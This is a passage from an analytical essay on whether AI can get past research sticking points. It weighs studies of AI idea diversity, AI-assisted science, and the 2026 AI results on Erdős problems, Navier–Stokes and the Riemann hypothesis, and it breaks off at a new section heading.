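Individually, the ideas were good. Expert reviewers who didn't know whether an idea came from the model or a person rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of 49 researchers, though most of those researchers had thought of theirs on the spot for the study. No person was asked for 4,000 ideas on one topic, as the model was, and most people would surely run out long before 200. It would be fairer to compare the model with many people who each contribute a few ideas.

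*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets that allow AI ideas to be compared with people's. The AI ideas were more alike in all five, with a pooled difference in similarity of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). In one dataset, 42 Dutch students thought of 774 new uses for everyday objects, and GPT-3 produced 781. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the gap may have changed since. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found less variety among ideas from separate AI sessions than among ideas from separate people, so the repetition isn't just a result of asking one session to keep going.

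A study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays comes closer to the question about a million copies, because it measured how many new ideas each extra essay added. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth reports in Persuasion that each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra AI essay, and that the gap grew with the number of essays. *Doom Researching* (2026) attributes the finding to Moon and colleagues, who call their measure the diversity growth rate. But applicants write about their own lives, which gives them material no model has. Researchers working on the same problem have mostly read the same papers, so their ideas probably overlap more than applicants' essays.

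### Answers from different models

Using several models should help if they have different weaknesses. To test how much models' answers differ, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

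Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and often much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. They measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang's data, at least 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so some of the convergence is real.

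It is unclear how much of this similarity is peculiar to AI, because neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

One of Jiang's measurements is easier to interpret. For each request, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250, and these came from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore seem to overlap a good deal without being copies of one another. The similarity scores support this, since answers from the least similar pairs of models scored about the same, on average, as answers with different ideas. This comparison is rough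 because the two studies used different sets of models, but it suggests that mixing models produces more variety than running one model many times.

Writing metaphors and mottoes is very different from doing research. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the variety of research proposals written by groups of agents, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Groups running DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than groups running GPT-5.1 on all 20 topics, by 1.43 on average. GPT-5.1 is newer and more capable, so a better model doesn't necessarily produce more varied ideas.

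### One search that runs for longer

A developer can let one system work for longer instead of running more copies. In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw a graph of concepts and their relations before proposing a hypothesis. On 100 questions from materials science and mechanics, these models' output was two to three times as varied as that of the comparison models, which suggests that training can increase variety.

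Pal and colleagues also let a system add to its graph for up to 2,000 rounds. According to DeBardeleben's summary, new concepts stopped taking the graph farther from its starting point after a few hundred rounds. The number of distinct concepts kept growing, and the system kept finding links between distant ones. Pal and colleagues write that the extra computing went mainly into recombination "within a bounded semantic space".

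A bounded space can still hold many ideas. A thousand concepts make 499,500 pairs, some of which may be valuable discoveries that nobody has considered. Materials scientists who started from the same question would probably stay within materials science too. But if the answer depends on a concept from outside the space, running the system for longer is unlikely to help. DeBardeleben concludes that at some point a fresh start or an experiment may be more useful than another round.

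### Scientists who use AI

In most AI-assisted research so far, people have chosen the topics and used AI as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) is the largest study of the effects of this use. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 310,957 papers (0.75%) whose authors had used AI.

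Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure the range, the researchers turned papers into embeddings, drew random batches, and calculated how far the most distant paper in a batch was from the batch's average position:

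max<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *c*‖

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the position of paper *i* and *c* is the average. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. It doesn't measure how science as a whole changed over time, although the study's abstract describes it as AI shrinking the range of topics studied, and Requarth repeats the claim. Fewer than one paper in 100 used AI, so the range of topics across all of science could have stayed the same or grown.

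It is also unclear whether AI caused the difference. Papers that use one family of methods share some vocabulary and can study only the topics that suit those methods. Papers that use electron microscopes might also cover less ground than average, but few people would conclude that microscopes narrow science. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. They found that how much AI a topic's researchers used had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but a strong relation to the amount of available data.

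James Evans, one of the researchers, offered a possible explanation, according to ERR Novaator's *Uuring*. He said scientists behave like herd animals and build huge datasets on popular problems. Those datasets make AI easy to use, which draws in still more researchers. If he is right, the crowding starts before anyone uses AI, and AI then adds to it. A better test of whether AI causes crowding would follow the same scientists before and after a new tool became available in some fields but not in others.

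Requarth thinks AI strengthens existing incentives. He says biomedical researchers depend on grants that only about 10% of applicants win, and universities judge them by how much they publish, so they choose safe projects and use AI to do more of them. This fits the evidence that scientists avoided risky topics before they had language models. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint by Evans and others that suggests something similar in computer science, where a breakthrough can draw so many researchers to the winning approach that fewer alternatives remain.

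The *Nature* study provides little evidence about the ideas that AI systems produce themselves, because most of the papers it covers used older methods that find patterns in data. Language models appear only in the most recent years.

### Ways of making AI systems explore more widely

The simplest remedy is to make a model's choice of words more random. Raising the temperature does this by making unlikely words more probable, but a high temperature tends to produce nonsense. Min-p sampling limits the damage by excluding words that are much less probable than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues tried it with a high temperature, and 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

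They tested different instructions instead, on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective instruction told the model it was a poet known for startling images. One measure of the variety of answers more than tripled, and the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. That count is also uncertain because many of the new answers were hard to classify. Much of the extra variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

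How agents work together also affects the variety of their ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, changing how the GPT-5.1 agents were connected increased variety on all 20 topics. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the agents in a research system often run on the same model and read the same sources, so they may agree on the same mistake. DeBardeleben suggests using several models that start from different assumptions or methods, though he offers this as a hypothesis. He also wants laboratories to keep some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Such experiments would help even if all the models shared a blind spot, because the results wouldn't depend on what the models had learned.

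Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate answers. A language model changes computer programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs go on to another round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this approach on the cap set problem, which asks how many points someone can choose in a many-dimensional grid without any three lying in a line. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the known bounds. Its developers kept several populations apart so that an early success in one couldn't take over the others.

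*GAE*, a paper on a newer system, criticizes such searches because their rules for changing programs usually stay fixed. Lenat had a similar problem with AM's fixed heuristics. Evolutionary search also needs an automatic test, so it suits problems like the cap set problem much better than disputes between rival theories that will take decades to settle.

Patel has proposed assigning some instances of a model to defend unpopular research programmes. A manager could then choose how to divide the effort, whereas Kitcher's chemists spread out only when they competed for a prize. Among Schaeffer's experiments, the closest to a test of this proposal instructed models to work out what most models would answer and then do something else. This made the most common idea less dominant, but the number of ideas again rose only to about 4.0. The instruction is a weak version of the proposal because it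 tells the model what to avoid without giving it a position to develop.

Assigning positions would ensure that somebody works on each one. It would also create advocates who can always find another excuse for their theory, so someone else would have to decide when to stop funding them. And a manager can assign only the programmes that people or models have already thought of, which would have included continental drift in 1930 but not special relativity in 1900.

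## What AI has solved in mathematics where known methods had stalled

Mathematicians have long suspected that some of their open problems needed an idea nobody had thought of, as physics did in 1900. These problems are the hardest test of Nielsen's argument because most other reasons for being stuck don't apply to them. Solving them takes no telescope or accelerator, and generations of experts had tried everything they knew. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the best-known ones, including the most famous.

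### Searching for programs

Early AI results on open problems came mostly from systems that search for good examples rather than proofs. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use evolutionary search. A mathematician supplies a scoring program and a simple program that produces a first answer, and a language model writes variations on the best programs so far. The search can succeed even if nearly all the variations fail, because the scoring program filters out the failures.

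The systems search for programs because a few lines of code can describe a huge object. Besides its result on the cap set problem, FunSearch found new rules for packing items into as few boxes as possible when the items arrive one at a time. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, which usually takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4 × 4 tables with 49. DeBardeleben recounts that AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years.

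In 2025 Tao and three colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 and matched it for 36, leaving eight where it fell short. AlphaEvolve mainly saved labour on these problems. One of the colleagues, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

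Another group used AlphaEvolve to find pairs of card shuffles with a large "*d*-invariant", a measure of how complicated the set of shuffles between them is. It wrote about 50 lines of code, which simplified to about five when the number of cards was a power of two. When the mathematicians studied those five lines, they found that the shuffles formed a many-dimensional cube, a pattern nobody had noticed in 50 years. The mathematicians had to recognize that the pattern was interesting, because AlphaEvolve was only increasing a score.

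The approach needs a score that rises as answers improve. Most proofs can't be scored this way, because an argument with a gap proves nothing. For proofs, developers have relied on language models that reason at length in words.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the site became a test for AI models. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found that mathematicians had already solved nine others in forgotten papers. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved nine of 353, for a few hundred dollars a problem.

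Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got further by making the problem sound easier than it was. Price later gave a newer model a problem about sets in which no number divides another. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years and had always started from Erdős's probabilistic approach. The model started from a different approach and produced a proof less than a page long.

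On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. Take *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four partners at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge now has 12 partners, and the grid has about 6*n* pairs. By choosing spacings that allow more and more such combinations, Erdős could reach

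*n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>

pairs, where *C* is a constant. He conjectured that no arrangement does better.

The model found arrangements that do, using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

The decisive idea linked distant fields. Schneier on Security's August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* convincingly explains why people had missed it. Most mathematicians thought Erdős was right, so they tried to prove the conjecture. A specialist in algebraic number theory who had set out to disprove it would probably have succeeded, but nobody with that training had any reason to try. Discrete geometers were therefore stuck on a problem for which another field had a suitable method, much as Diaconis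 was until he could ask a Soviet mathematician. This counts against Nielsen's "always", but it is little evidence of what AI can do where no field has a method.

Once people knew about the link, they used it too and improved on the model's result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how many different sums and products a set of numbers must produce. This is what Nielsen's premise about reuse predicts.

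### A side result about the zeta function

In August a team at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to values of *s* where the sum itself grows without limit. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from one well-understood set, every *s* that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

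Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a related question, what share of the zeros must lie on Riemann's line. People had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies check its approaches, while people did little more than encourage it. The paper lists Claude as its author but describes a slightly larger human role, crediting Jarred Sumner with guiding the investigation.

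James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have found one. Anthropic more modestly said the result showed how AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' own ideas. Maynard also saw no way for this kind of approach to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### Whose idea the Navier–Stokes result was

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes:

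∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and *f* is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

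Most experts left out the force *f*, assuming it made no difference. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force might be a way to cause a blow-up. About a year before the result, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and several language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, the simpler case in which *ν* is zero, blow up.

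In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that solutions to the full Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. *Navier-Stokes*, an article on the Portuguese-language site Tempo, gives OpenAI's account of the work, which started on 1 September. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove a blow-up. The agents first settled a problem about the Euler equations, then solved the Navier-Stokes problem about 88 hours after the start.

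Buckmaster, however, alleged that OpenAI had turned to forcing only after it heard rumours of his work with Alpöge, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted to deny Alpöge credit because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster had used an OpenAI tool during the project, so he asked whether the model had seen his prompts. By his account, Bubeck said it hadn't, but wouldn't say whether OpenAI had trained the model on users' data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

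The public record doesn't settle who is right. The official versions of the problem that require a blow-up allow an outside force, so agents working on one of them could have tried forcing without hearing any rumour. But very few people had thought forcing worth trying, and a hint about which version to work on could have saved a lot of searching. Either way, the decisive step was a known technique that hardly anyone had tried. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the idea first, and Buckmaster insists that they deserve the credit.

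Some mathematicians may feel that the agents solved the problem as written but not the one people cared about. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blow-up without outside force. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Tao described their written argument as readable but incomplete.

### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. (Others count 377 or 706 results.) OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, so the model produced roughly one family for every eleven problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Unusually, OpenAI reported the number of attempts. Tao had said that earlier systems' successes were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures".

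The most important result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have a simple formula that estimates how many primes there are below a number *x*. Ignoring smaller factors, its error is at most about

*x*<sup>*θ*</sup>

where *θ* is how far to the right the zeros of the zeta function extend. The Riemann hypothesis says that *θ* is 1/2, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that it is less than 1. Below 10<sup>100</sup> there are about 4 × 10<sup>97</sup> primes. If *θ* were 0.9, the estimate would be off by up to about 10<sup>90</sup>, which is already a tiny fraction of the total. With *θ* at 1/2, the error would be about 10<sup>50</sup>.

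Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts had underestimated how far existing ideas could go on a problem they knew extremely well, so their opinion that some other problem needs a new concept now deserves less weight.

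### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a version that covers a wider family of functions. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In October, Tao had speculated that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

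Alpöge started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 of a similar statement, in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to limit the number of solutions, *N*, to an equation. He built a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at every solution, and zero *m* times over, in the sense that *x*³ is zero three times over at *x* = 0. Counted this way, a polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so

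*N* ≤ *D* / *m*

A larger *m* therefore gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians usually show that a polynomial is zero *m* times over at some point by checking its derivatives there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and for decades nobody could adapt the argument to them.

Alpöge's substitute was a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repeated zero. In the announcement, excerpted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude had suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or a thousand when *X* is a million.

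*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. The chain, combined with other tools from number theory, gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would break that limit, so there are none. Riemann already knew that the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none on the other side either, and all the zeros must lie on the line.

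Alpöge chose the direction. He had said in 2014 that his dream was to solve this problem, and he recognised one of the arguments OpenAI had released as a form of Stepanov's, without the repeated zeros. He and Claude worked from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. He steered Claude towards a setting that could combine two quite different ideas, but wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He also warned that his description of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

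A list of approaches that Anthropic published, apparently from Claude's attempt in August, includes one based on a tower of theta lifts, with the verdict "no escape". That approach may have little in common with the use of theta lifts that worked three months later. Still, anyone who had read the list as a set of dead ends might have avoided theta lifts.

### A proof that nobody could read

Alpöge published only a Lean proof, about 17 million lines long. He had also tried producing an English version, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages, but decided not to release it. Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. By the next day, several groups had run the code and found no errors.

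A computer can check only what someone has written down, so people still have to make sure that the code means what it should. Torres summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed for any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the famous one, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement without extra assumptions, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted it.

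None of this explained why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that science is about "why" and that the code didn't answer that question at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. But shorter versions of the proof soon followed, including the six-page note by Olga Holtz that MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes.

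| Version | Date | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 20 November | 17 million lines | The whole proof |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | An account for people that still rests on 13 unproved statements |
| Luke Sernau, colleagues and Claude, in Lean | 25 November | 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact form | The whole proof |
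| Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | The central mechanism |

In five days, the complete proof shrank to less than 1/200 of its original length. The first version was unreadable largely because Alpöge released it before anyone had tidied it up.

Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The written proof may therefore be unchecked, even though Lean accepted the code.

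Unreadable proofs also affect Nielsen's premise that researchers reuse what has worked, because people can't reuse a method they don't understand. The field would have an answer but no new method that people could use. An AI system might still be able to reuse the method, in which case what counts as a known method would begin to depend on whether people or machines are doing the work.

### Masullo's draft

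A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof covering an even wider family of functions, and had planned to spend another year on it. According to Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, he avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without giving him credit.

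Conrad said that the approach was completely different from Alpöge's and that he knew of no major gaps. About eight hours after the draft appeared, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The draft is also unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

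Vakil published when he did only because Alpöge had gone first, so the timing of the two announcements isn't evidence of a simultaneous discovery. So far there is only one proof, and Masullo's strategy is still a draft. If it can be made to work, it will show that one stubborn person could have got past this sticking point without AI, given enough years.

### New mathematics or a new connection

One reason mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis, Tao told Patel in March 2026, is that they were fairly sure a solution would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection "between two previously unconnected areas of mathematics" (quoted in Understanding AI). The proof has at least the second, since it uses theta lifts to carry an argument about polynomials over to the primes. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the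 last 50 years. Tao was therefore right about what the problem required, though he didn't suggest in that remark that AI would make the connection within eight months.

It is harder to say whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics. Alpöge calls some of its ideas new. In August the essay on Schneier's site had argued that AI models were good at recombining ideas but had not yet built a substantial new theory, and nobody has clearly shown that this proof contains one.

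Perhaps the distinction between combining known ideas and introducing a new concept is less sharp than it sounds. Coordinates join algebra to geometry, which are both much older, but most people would still call coordinates a new concept. They became one because mathematicians went on using them for many other problems. If mathematicians come to use chains of theta lifts in the same way, they may later decide that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis introduced a new concept, although it looked like a combination of known ideas in 2026.

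### Whether the argument survives

These results might seem to refute Nielsen. Before November, the Riemann hypothesis was as good an example as any of a problem where known methods had failed, and people had said so in advance. A mathematician and a model solved it in six weeks. Someone could reply that they built the proof from existing tools, so known methods hadn't really failed. But if people can say that after any success, no success could count against Nielsen's argument. Kuhn listed his signs of crisis to avoid this circularity.

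The results show that AI can get past points where known methods stall, at least in mathematics. Nielsen didn't quite deny this. He said that AI won't necessarily help with every bottleneck, and that progress at a sticking point comes from trying many different ideas. Much of what happened in 2026 fits the second point. Claude went through 650 failed ideas in August, and in September OpenAI set groups of agents to prove opposite answers to the same question. But machines did most of the trying. If they can supply varied ideas as well as do the routine work, Nielsen's remedy of trying many ideas no longer gives a reason to expect that people will be needed.

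A computer can check a finished proof in hours, without waiting for a century of astronomical observations, so his defenders could reasonably argue instead that mathematics is a special case. But quick checking explains less than it seems to. A universal search could run the same check on every possible proof and never get near a long one. Lean can confirm that a small intermediate result is true, but not that it will be useful. Even for a 76,000-line proof, someone has to choose well repeatedly before there is a finished proof to check.

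That ability is close to the taste Patel asked about. Alpöge supplied much of that taste for the Riemann hypothesis, so the quasi-Riemann result is better evidence that models have some of their own. OpenAI's model solved most of the October problems from a single prompt. Quick checks may have mattered most during training, when a model can learn from many attempts which directions tend to lead to a proof.

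If so, models should do much worse where nobody can run such checks. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, expects the methods to extend to anything that people can definitely test. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions one failure outside that range, in which an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The case is relevant, but it is weak evidence because it is a single failure on a problem that has also defeated physicists for decades.

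In May, François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath told Physics World that building new theories in mathematics was "completely out of reach" for AI. A proof is either right or wrong, but mathematicians judge a new theory by whether others keep using it. That judgment can take decades, and the oldest of the AI results in this section, on unit distances, is less than seven months old.

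## What AI systems do in laboratory science and in choosing research

Lean can often check a proof within seconds, but finding out whether a new solid would improve batteries takes much longer, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. A simulation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether the solid is stable. Making the solid can take months, and researchers then have to interpret the measurements before these count as evidence. Biomedical tests are also slow, costly and only partly informative, according to Zitnik (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A laboratory can seldom try 650 ideas that fail, as Claude did with the zeta function, so it matters much more which ideas it tries first.

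### AlphaFold and the measurements behind it

Nielsen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlphaFold, AI's best-known success in science, is mainly a story of data acquisition and "really isn't about AI". Experimenters had measured about 180,000 protein structures, and fitting a model to them took only a tiny fraction of the total investment.

Nielsen is right about where the money went, but the cost of a step doesn't show how hard it was to think of. He says himself that structural biologists found AlphaFold a shock and an enormous advance. If the model had followed easily from the data, they would hardly have been so surprised. AlphaFold mainly saves labour, since biologists could already measure a protein's shape.

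Patel asked whether such a model explains anything. General relativity comes down to a few equations, and it accounted for Mercury's orbit without anyone having designed it to. AlphaFold has roughly 100 million parameters that nobody can read as a theory. Nielsen described three possible views:

- An explanation should be simple and account for a lot, so AlphaFold is a useful model but not an explanation.
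- AlphaFold isn't an explanation itself but may contain many small ones that researchers can dig out. Some experts think the chess champion Magnus Carlsen took strategies from the program AlphaZero in this way, though he hasn't confirmed it.
- Models like AlphaFold are a new type of explanation, which people can use in new ways, for instance by merging two models or distilling a large one into a small one.

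Nielsen finds the last view the most interesting. He compares these models to an equation 100 pages long. A physicist who arrived at such an equation in 1920 had to give up, but today software can keep working on it and sometimes reaches a simple answer.

A biologist who only needs the shape of one protein can ignore this dispute. It matters when researchers face a problem unlike the ones the model learned from. A model that only predicts well may not carry over to new problems the way an explanation such as Newton's does, and the first network trained on orbits did not. The second view is the easiest to test, because researchers can examine AlphaFold's internal workings, but Nielsen didn't know how much of this anyone had done.

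### Google's Co-Scientist

AlphaFold answers one kind of question. Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, described in *Nature*, takes a research goal in ordinary language and proposes hypotheses. It runs on Google's Gemini model. Some of its agents search the literature and suggest ideas, and others criticise and rewrite them. The ideas then compete in pairs, and each gets an Elo rating, like a chess player. Under the Elo system, an idea rated *d* points above another should win with probability

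1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Co-Scientist follows this routine for every goal, so in one sense it is a mechanical method that anyone can apply. But its results depend on the ideas Gemini can generate. In Google's own tests, dividing the work among agents improved the results. However, Bisht and colleagues cite a study of other AI research systems in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the way developers had arranged it accounted for only 1.5%.

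Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its own ideas rose the longer it ran. Because the ratings come from the system's own comparisons, the rise doesn't show that the later ideas were better. In a small test on 11 goals, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

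Laboratory tests are better evidence. The table shows four of them.

| Problem | What experts took from its proposals | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | 5 of the 30 top-ranked drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 targets | Drugs for 2 of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
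| How certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species | The top-ranked hypothesis | It matched a finding not yet published |

The result of three out of five is hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs that oncologists picked unaided would pass the same test. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead.

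KIRA6, the drug in the second row, is closer to a new idea, though researchers had already explored its target in this leukaemia. It halved growth in one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic cells. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines, halving growth took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug affected them less than the non-leukaemic cells it ought to spare. Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in a dish doesn't guarantee a drug will help patients.

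Biologists wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, get into so many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed within two days that the DNA uses tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. A research group had reached the same conclusion by experiment but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't have read the paper. However, the people who wrote the question knew that it had an answer and what sort of answer it was, while researchers who are stuck don't know whether they are asking the right question.

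Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, had it design a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, in a semi-automated reactor. This produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes, which is encouraging but not a confirmed success.

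### Robin and the follow-up experiment

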